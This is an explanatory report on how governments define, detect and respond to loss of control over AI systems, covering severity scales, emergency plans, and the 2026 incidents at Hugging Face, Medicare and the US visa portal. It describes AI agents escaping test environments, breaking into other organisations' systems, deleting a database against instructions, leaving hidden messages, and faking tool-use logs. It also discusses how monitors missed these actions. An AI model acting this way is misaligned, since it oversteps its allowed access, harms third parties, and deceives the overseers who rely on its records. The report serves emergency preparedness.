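# How governments plan for and respond to a loss of control over AI systems

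## Loss of control as an emergency for government

Governments have begun to plan for an emergency in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and its owner cannot simply switch it off. None has yet faced a catastrophic case, but smaller ones have occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set a cybersecurity exam for a group of its AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line and little human direction. The agents got out of the test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers, in search of material that would help them pass. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems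 only on 19 July.

That breach ended within three days. The case would be harder if the system kept running somewhere else. A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Most of the hardware is in data centres, which are buildings that house servers and supply them with power and network links. A government that wants to stop an AI system therefore has to know where the copies of its weights are and which data centres are running them.

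### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus assessment by an international group of experts, is a common reference point. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This threshold is deliberately high and excludes today's cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. An earlier edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 definition includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and also covers gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. The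 Report's chapter on loss of control leaves out this gradual form, which in any case fits badly with emergency planning because it has no clear starting point.

Lawmakers have defined loss of control more broadly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 lists seven conditions, any one of which is enough, including a system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, takes a middle position, defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous,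 general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Everyday usage is looser. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, he meant the July breach.

In the International AI Safety Report, "loss of control" is a condition that is costly or impossible to reverse. A "loss-of-control incident" is any event, even a small and recoverable one, in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control. Neither term requires an AI system to end up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through disruption alone. For example, a government that can no longer keep its ports or payment system working has lost control of them, even if nothing else has taken over.

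### Apollo's three degrees

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for organising these definitions. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people testing them. The scheme ranks events in three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

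A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. In one example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. In a fictional scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and staff eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is total and permanent. The standard example is human extinction, and the Playbook illustrates a catastrophe on that scale with a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of agriculture.

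The threshold between the first two degrees is an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. It is based on work by the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 set thresholds for how large a loss makes a hazard a national-level event. Stix and colleagues took the highest of the department's economic thresholds, $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The department's threshold for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI incident that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore be a national-level event by the department's standard but only a Deviation by Apollo's.

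The degrees are based on a review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Stix and colleagues first looked for passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They then kept those that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. Only 12 of these described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve infrastructure disruption and two involve engineered pandemics. The other four involve war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated losses range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight scenarios count as Bounded, four as Strict and none as a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" does not properly cover today's failures.

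I would not lean on that inference very hard.

The scenarios are a poor guide to the incidents a government will actually face, because authors write about disasters and seldom about minor problems, and the review kept only outcomes whose cost could be estimated. Stix and colleagues also measured both severity and persistence with a single money figure, so their chart cannot distinguish a short, ruinous event from a long, moderately expensive one. The review does show that officials who want to rehearse a worked-out case have only about a dozen to choose from.

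Read literally, the definitions sort the same three events very differently.

| Definition | An agent deletes a firm's database | Agents break into another firm for three days | Hospitals and ports fail and the AI resists removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Yes, if recovery is extremely costly |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | No | Yes, while no clear path back exists |
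| Somani and colleagues | No | Arguable | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, though Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant this | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Deviation | Deviation, unless losses pass $1.4 billion | Bounded |

None of these definitions works well as a trigger for emergency measures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, which gives an idea of how often a wide definition would trigger such measures. The narrow definition could delay action, because officials would first have to know that regaining control was extremely costly, and they may learn that only by trying. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

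### Misuse, malfunction and the first hours

Misuse and ordinary software failures can do the same damage as a loss of control over an AI system. In misuse, a person directs the system towards harm, and so still controls it. In an ordinary software failure, a program breaks or gives wrong results, and engineers can restart it or restore an earlier version without anything working against them. In a loss of control, nobody is directing the system, and the usual ways of stopping it fail, either because it acts to prevent them or because many systems interact faster than people can intervene.

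Loss of control can overlap with misuse and malfunction. Someone may instruct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less power over such systems, and the misuse then becomes a loss of control. A malfunction can also grow into one. Stix and colleagues count malfunctions as a possible cause of loss of control alongside misalignment, in which an AI system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intend.

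In the first hours the victim sees only symptoms, such as unfamiliar logins, deleted records or a service that stays down. A criminal with an AI tool, a faulty update and a runaway agent can each cause these. To tell the three apart, an investigator needs to know who started the program, what instructions it had and what it did next. Those records usually sit with the AI developer or the company that rents out the servers. In July the developer itself did not notice suspicious activity until six days after the breach ended. Even with the records, the reason for an agent's behaviour may stay unclear. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI could only tentatively explain why it had written them.

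### The stages of a response

Proposals for handling a loss of control borrow their sequence of steps from computer security. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches these steps to the incident-handling guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The first step is preparation. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and verification means confirming that it is real and working out what kind of event it is. Containment stops the system from spreading or acting, but does not necessarily remove it. Neutralisation removes the threat, and recovery restores what the incident and the response have broken.

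Authorities have to neutralise the system before they lift containment. Gruetzemacher argues that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other machines, and that if authorities reconnect the network before finding them, they will have to contain the system again. They will be under strong pressure to reconnect early, because cutting networks or power also does serious harm.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, reasoning that a response should still work when both go badly. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, which prescribes automatic interruptions for accidents among interacting systems and step-by-step escalation against an AI system that works to undermine human control. Officials cannot choose between these responses until they have some idea which situation they face.

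Loss of control over an AI system is more like a cyberattack than a flood, because human hackers also respond to the people trying to stop them and operate across borders. But some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than officials can meet and decide, and an adversarial AI system could adapt to each countermeasure at that pace. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant resources before anyone detects it.

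Another difference is that an AI system might copy itself to servers abroad. The government would then need the other state's cooperation or, in the alternative Gruetzemacher gives, have to violate its sovereignty. It is uncertain how close AI systems are to spreading this way. In February 2026, before the July breach, the International AI Safety Report assessed that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. In one laboratory study, though, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers.

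A government may also have to regain control of a system it does not own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which a group of scientists wrote for the United Nations, puts the private sector's share of notable AI models in 2025 at 91%. Government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share, so in an emergency the state would depend on a company for knowledge of the system as well as access to it. Working through the company would not be enough for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the producer can neither monitor how people use the model nor intervene.

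### How likely is a catastrophic case?

Experts disagree widely about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against human oversight, and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics think AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed for a loss of control, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other researchers consider human extinction plausible. The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

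Some of the warnings that followed were much starker. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" that AI systems will take over within six to 12 months, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Both men have inside knowledge of the technology, but Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate from a social media post, and Christiano's phrase doesn't include a probability. The UN panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, as Rudaw reported it. This is a more modest claim than it sounds, because there would be no guarantee even if the risk were very small.

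Stix and colleagues give no probability either, but they argue that once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster, safety requires that none of them ever malfunctions in a way that causes one, and no complex technology has met that standard. The argument is sound, but it gives no basis for estimating when the failure would come, or whether it would disrupt banks for a week or do far more harm.

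*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review of the evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It assesses whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. The overall rating is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two available studies of autonomous replication conflict, and the evidence leans against situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

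Uuk and colleagues covered AI systems available up to mid-2025, so their evidence does not include the July breach. The breach weakens the case of sceptics who rely on monitoring, because OpenAI noticed it so late. It gives much less support to the idea of machines that seek power, because OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exam. Better evidence on the most dangerous abilities may never arrive, because a realistic test of whether an AI system can escape permanently would mean giving one the chance to do so.

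Politicians have to act on the evidence available. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that he acknowledged critics might be right that AI will develop safely. He still preferred precaution, and plans to reintroduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A government that doubts the case for such a ban can still want an emergency plan, because it would give up far less than with a ban if the critics are right.

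## What an emergency plan has to settle in advance

Officials use an emergency plan to make decisions in advance, so that they do not have to argue about them while an AI system is still running. The plan sets out how bad an incident must be before the government steps in, who declares an emergency, and what that person may order without asking anyone else. It also covers routine details, such as whom to call at night and which hospital records exist on paper.

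Most of the advice comes from four proposals. The earliest, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), sets out three scenarios for the US federal government: an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users get round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It asks how the government would notice each one and what it could then do. Somani and colleagues at RAND deal only with loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, reports on exercises about a robot insurgency in which players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese emergency rules with AI companies' safety policies and with European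 and American law.

The evidence for each item in these plans is thin, so the case for it is mostly argument. Wasil and colleagues' scenarios rest on five assumptions, which they defend as plausible but not certain. Two of these are that AI systems could speed up their own development and that developers may fail to control an AI agent's goals. An exercise shows what its players wished they had, which may differ from what would have helped.

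The proposals also disagree about what a plan is for. Zhang and colleagues compare AI emergencies to fires and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model becomes dangerous enough. The players in the robot exercises wanted a detailed response plan, which is closer to a fire escape. Wasil and colleagues would set up an AI emergency unit inside government, while Somani and colleagues want developers to write and practise escalation protocols. A government needs both prevention and a response plan, but a company's safety policy will be of little use once the model is running on somebody else's servers.

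### Severity levels and their triggers

A severity scale can measure harm, loss of control, or what a model is capable of.

Harm is the easiest to count. Officials can measure deaths, money lost and hours without electricity whatever the cause, so they can set a severity level before they know whether an AI system is responsible. They can also reuse the scales they already have for floods and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's AI safety law, Senate Bill 53. But harm comes late, so a system that has copied itself to forty servers without hurting anyone would score zero on this measure.

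A scale based on whether the operator can still stop the AI, and how far it has spread, would flag that system. The government can use such a scale only if the developer and the hosting company share what they know.

Capability thresholds come earlier still. Many AI companies have a frontier safety policy, which lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards to apply if a model has them. Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk, calls these "if-then commitments". They appeal because people who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a similar framework in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that no developer should accept.

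Test results can be hard to interpret. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, a model sometimes tries to deceive its developers or hack its data centre, but the attempts look unmotivated, and the evaluators don't think they could tell if it were lying. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and warned that models may behave differently when tested. A worrying test result is therefore a good reason to put more staff on call and tighten security around the weights, but not to cut power to a data centre.

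A plan must then say how low to set each trigger. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post, proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and argues that escalation has to come early enough for other countries to help with containment. But low triggers also cause false alarms, and a minister alerted to every reported incident would soon stop reading the alerts.

Measured thresholds and officials' judgement are both useful for deciding when to escalate. Officials cannot easily evade a numerical threshold, and participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* asked for escalation thresholds agreed beforehand. But nobody can set a threshold for an event nobody has imagined, so judgement is needed as well. One workable combination is to raise the escalation level automatically when a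 measured threshold is crossed, and to let a named official raise it sooner on their own judgement. Lowering it would always require a written decision.

### Who declares, and what they may order

A head of government can impose serious hardship on the public and will answer for it afterwards, but may be asleep, abroad or badly briefed. A technical agency would understand the AI system better and could decide faster, though few people would accept a regulator switching off a city's networks on its own authority. A committee draws on more knowledge but takes longer to decide.

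American proposals tend to refer decisions to the political level. Wasil and colleagues would have their emergency unit alert national security advisers, and the robot insurgency exercises put the choices before a simulated cabinet committee. That is right for measures that could close ports or hospitals, but it wastes hours when the steps are smaller. A plan can give a duty official the power to declare a lower level of emergency for a day, and name the deputy who decides if the minister does not answer.

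The plan should also settle what that official may do at once, because deciding this in advance saves time. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. It recommends that international bodies keep ready-made tools for particular situations, though their use will still depend on political will at the time. The drawback is that an order written in advance may not suit the actual emergency. Disconnecting a data centre may stop a runaway agent, but it may also take down a hospital system hosted there.

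Whether officials approve an action in advance or decide on it during the emergency can sensibly depend on how easily it can be undone. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after complaints about the results. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a small example of an emergency response, and such a pause does little damage if it turns out to be a mistake. Suspending an account, saving logs and blocking new copies of a model are similar, so officials can approve these in advance. Cutting a region's internet connection needs a decision at the time. In either case, the official needs legal authority for the order, which a plan cannot create by itself.

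Companies' advance commitments are weaker than governments' advance orders because companies can withdraw them. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so by December 2025, according to a count that Zhang and colleagues cite. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the law should require such policies. Under their proposal, China would approve a new model only if its developer had such a policy and the model passed tests for catastrophic risks.

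### Contacts, stocks and exercises

In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, some employees of the AI company believe that its new system threatens national security, but they do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose at least one government hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. A plan needs a hotline so that people unknown to the government can report a problem, and a list of named contacts at each developer, cloud provider and network operator so that the government can reach them quickly. The list should be on paper and include a second way to reach each person, because the incident may have disabled email or made it unsafe.

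The government also has to decide whether to keep the experts it will need on staff or bring them in from outside during an emergency. Permanent staff know the procedures and already have security clearance, but few agencies can match what AI companies pay. Outside experts cost little until they are needed, but paperwork may then delay them, so any clearance that would take longer than the emergency has to start beforehand. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the law and AI research institute LawAI, recommends faster clearance and better federal recruitment, and categorizes the technical skills a crisis would require.

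Stocks and backups get less attention than models and thresholds, although players in the robot exercises listed stronger infrastructure as one of three priorities, along with the response plan and rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents. Planners can choose between general resilience and equipment specifically for AI incidents. Offline copies of patient records, spare control units for water plants and fuel for generators also help after a storm or a criminal attack, so they are no-regret measures, worth taking whatever the cause of the emergency. Clean computers for examining a suspect model have a narrower use, but they cost little compared with the general measures, and without them investigators may have to study the model on a network it has already entered.

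Wasil and colleagues want developers to secure model weights before building sufficiently capable systems, because a leaked or stolen copy could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond.

All four proposals favour practice, but they differ on who should do it. Wasil and colleagues want regular government drills, and Somani and colleagues want developers to train. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies, hosting providers and agencies regularly replay past incidents and near misses. Everyone can check a replay against what happened, but replays don't prepare anyone for a case worse than any so far, so invented disasters are useful too. A tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, tests judgement at little cost. Only a live drill will reveal practical faults such as a wrong telephone number or a missing key to the backup generator. Public health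 offers a model for drills across borders. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise, Polaris II, to test how information and staff would move in a major outbreak.

### An illustrative severity table

The table below is an illustration, not any government's policy. Its money thresholds for Levels 3 and 4 come from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the other numbers are invented. Any one trigger is enough to reach a level. The lead agency directs the response.

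| Level | Triggers | Who decides | What they may order at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local | An agent exceeds its instructions inside its operator's own systems | Operator's duty engineer | Stop the agent and save the logs |
| 2. Serious | An agent enters another organisation's computers; the operator cannot stop it within one hour; losses pass $1 million | Duty official at the lead agency | Call in cleared experts; suspend named accounts |
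| 3. Emergency | Copies run on machines the operator does not control; the system resumes after two attempts to stop it; one essential service fails in two regions for six hours; losses pass $100 million | Minister, or a named deputy after 30 minutes without an answer | Isolate named data centres for 24 hours; switch essential services to manual operation |
| 4. Catastrophe | Two dozen deaths; two essential services fail nationwide for 24 hours; losses pass $1 billion | Head of government | Wider network cuts, which lapse after 72 hours unless renewed |

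The coding agent that wiped a company's production database stayed inside the firm's own systems, so the incident is Level 1, and the government has nothing to do unless the losses pass $1 million. The July breach would have reached Level 2 as soon as the agents entered Hugging Face's computers. But a trigger works only once somebody has noticed the incident, and with OpenAI's own monitoring, nobody would have raised the alarm for another eight days.

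Suppose a large incident begins at 09:00, when hospitals in two regions find their administrators locked out and nobody knows why. If the failure continues, the six-hour trigger raises the incident to Level 3 at 15:00. If staff find that an AI system is involved, disconnect it at 10:00 and again at 10:45, and see it running again at 11:00, the incident reaches Level 3 then, four hours earlier. If hospitals and ports are both failing nationwide by 18:00, Level 4 follows at 18:00 the next day, or sooner if deaths or losses trigger it.

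With the control trigger, the minister can act sooner and knows which system to stop. The harm trigger works even if the cause is a faulty software update, but at 15:00 the minister cannot name a data centre to act against and can usefully do only one thing, which is move the hospitals to manual operation. The 24-hour wait for Level 4 is also hard to defend when two services have already collapsed, and a sensible head of government would declare it early.

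### The plans that exist

China has gone furthest in placing AI within its general emergency system. Since the early 2000s, that system has followed a scheme called "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is the set of written contingency plans, and the "three systems" are the organisations, procedures and laws that put them into effect. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that call for "mass monitoring and prevention".

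China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has applied them to AI. In the first, prevention and preparedness, companies write their procedures and set up channels to the authorities. In the second, monitoring and early warning, TC260 recommends automatic, real-time checks on a model's inputs and outputs. The third, response and rescue, means limiting the harm, for example by suspending access to the model. The fourth, recovery and reconstruction, includes finding out what went wrong and changing the procedures. TC260's guidelines, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

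This is more than most governments have written down, but the guidelines are for companies that offer generative AI services, and Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophe. Their own proposal mostly covers the first two phases. A smaller case in early 2026 gives some idea of how the system works in practice. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails and core production data. The authorities responded quickly, but OpenClaw was a product that users could simply stop using.

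The United States has no public federal plan for an AI system that its own developer cannot stop, though an existing plan could apply to some AI incidents. Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim. An AI agent that broke into a company could trigger this process just as a human hacker would. But the plan predates such agents and has no procedure for finding copies of a model or switching them off. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 only recommends that federal incident-response playbooks take account of AI systems, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint with gaps in coverage and authority. A classified plan could exist, but the companies and hospitals that would have to carry it out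 could not rehearse it.

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of possible national emergencies, with a likelihood and a reasonable worst case for each acute risk. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem to be handled through ordinary policy, and gave disinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of possible harms. It gave ministries and local councils no worst-case scenario to use in planning for a loss of control.

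In the European Union, the Code of Practice leaves much of the planning to developers. Each developer defines its own risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier. Authorities could use those estimates to prepare in advance. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, based on their severity. The shortest is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a long time if the system is still spreading.

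### Scoring 24 countries

The broadest comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, which uses public documents to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators, each divided into yes-or-no questions (130 in total). For each indicator, a country is placed in tier S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. The assessors start at the top and stop at the first tier whose conditions the country meets, rather than adding up points. They publish no overall score or ranking.

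The indicator for emergency response covers six things: an emergency plan or procedure that includes AI, arrangements for agencies to coordinate, an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, the handling of a real AI incident since 2024, reviews or improvements after incidents, and records of systems being restored or corrections checked. A country with a plan and coordination arrangements, but no exercise or incident, gets a B. One exercise raises the grade to an A, and evidence of a review after an incident would then raise it to an S.

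Around 40% of the countries reached tier S or A on this indicator, compared with about two-thirds for monitoring risks. Only seven of the 24 reached those tiers for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, and only five for controls on deployment, which include the means to suspend or withdraw a system. High-income countries did better overall. A "no" means only that the assessors found no public evidence by 31 August 2026, so a secretive government may be better prepared than its tier suggests. The study also leaves out military uses of AI.

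The opposite error, overrating a government's readiness, is at least as likely. The conditions for emergency response don't include severity levels, triggers or a named person who can declare an emergency, so a government can earn an A with a plan that covers AI, a rule on coordination and a single exercise, without having agreed when to act.

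## Detecting an incident and informing the government

In 2026 governments took from a few days to several months to learn of an incident. Part of the delay was the time before anyone discovered what an AI agent had done, and the rest was the time the discoverer took to tell the government. Reporting laws can shorten only the second part, because their deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

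### Who is in a position to notice

The developer sees the most of what an agent does, including the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. But the developer cannot see copies that run on other people's machines, and it has far more logs than its staff can read. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's search for past incidents this summer covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The logs may also be wrong. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out that outside investigators had found agents faking records of their tool use and trying to alter transcripts.

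A victim can see the damage but usually cannot tell who caused it. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. If an agent uses a website much as a person would, the victim may not notice anything. For example, a visa application that an agent left half-finished looks like one that a human applicant abandoned.

Cloud and network operators know which customer rents which machines, how hard those machines are working and where their traffic goes, but they mostly cannot tell what a program is for. During the July breach, the agents used an account at a storage company and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as staging posts. Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor the barriers between its customers had been breached. An operator that watches only for break-ins to its own platform would have had no reason to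 raise the alarm.

An intelligence or cyber agency can compare reports from many victims and may spot a pattern that none of them could see alone. It can't see what happens in a company's test environment unless the company shows it. In the Australian case described below, the national signals intelligence agency learned of the break-in from the affected agency, five days after OpenAI's email.

Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about a problem and keeps quiet. In late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. A member of that team could have told a regulator. California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives whistleblowers some protection (Jacobs, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, 2025). A federal whistleblower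 bill has been in committee since May 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But employees can report only what someone inside the company has noticed, and in May a member of the OpenAI team could have described little more than a test in which agents broke the rules.

### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised the alarm twice before the breach. On 27 June, one of them flagged agents scanning the company's research network, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. A second alert came on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had knocked out an internal software service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they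 knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents found another way onto the internet.

The public versions of OpenAI's products run with an automatic reviewer that checks what an agent is about to do. This reviewer was not running in the test environment, where OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the breach and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

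The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents misbehaving on its own servers, which had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Responders found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI therefore learned that its own agents were responsible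 partly by following up a different incident, and partly because Hugging Face had investigated the attack and published its findings.

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the breach to notice anything and nine to understand what had happened. It then moved quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement within five days of its start, but the report did not identify the culprit. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, a White House official told Reuters in *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). It is unclear who briefed him. Casar complained on 2 September that OpenAI's answer to his questions did not name any government agency it had informed, so the White House may have learned of the incident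 from the public announcement.

Officials responded slowly, mostly by asking questions. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing, concerned that it had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 16 November California sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

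### The Medicare portal, June to September

The Australian case took much longer to surface. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, did not notice the intrusion. Information Age reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

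OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before it told Services Australia, sending an email at 2.42am on 10 September to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness after the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, and rated its impact as low. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline.

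The prime minister's office and the National Office of Cyber Security learned of the case on 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the break-in. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier in the year, learned of it the same day. A representative of the responsible minister had asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia had not, because staff had been treating the matter as an ordinary cyber incident.

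Services Australia rated the incident by the harm it had found. Under the illustrative severity table in the previous section, an agent's entry into another organisation's computers would have qualified as Level 2, and a duty official would have received the case as soon as somebody read the email. OpenAI's silence also left the weakness in the portal open for 88 days after the agent found it, during which any human hacker could have used it too.

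Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late notice. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The visa applications, May to October

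In the third case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests, without breaking anything. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August, which matches MeriTalk (2026). PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, probably by mistake. It also reports that Anthropic told officials about the applications on 8 October, and that the department had not processed any of them.

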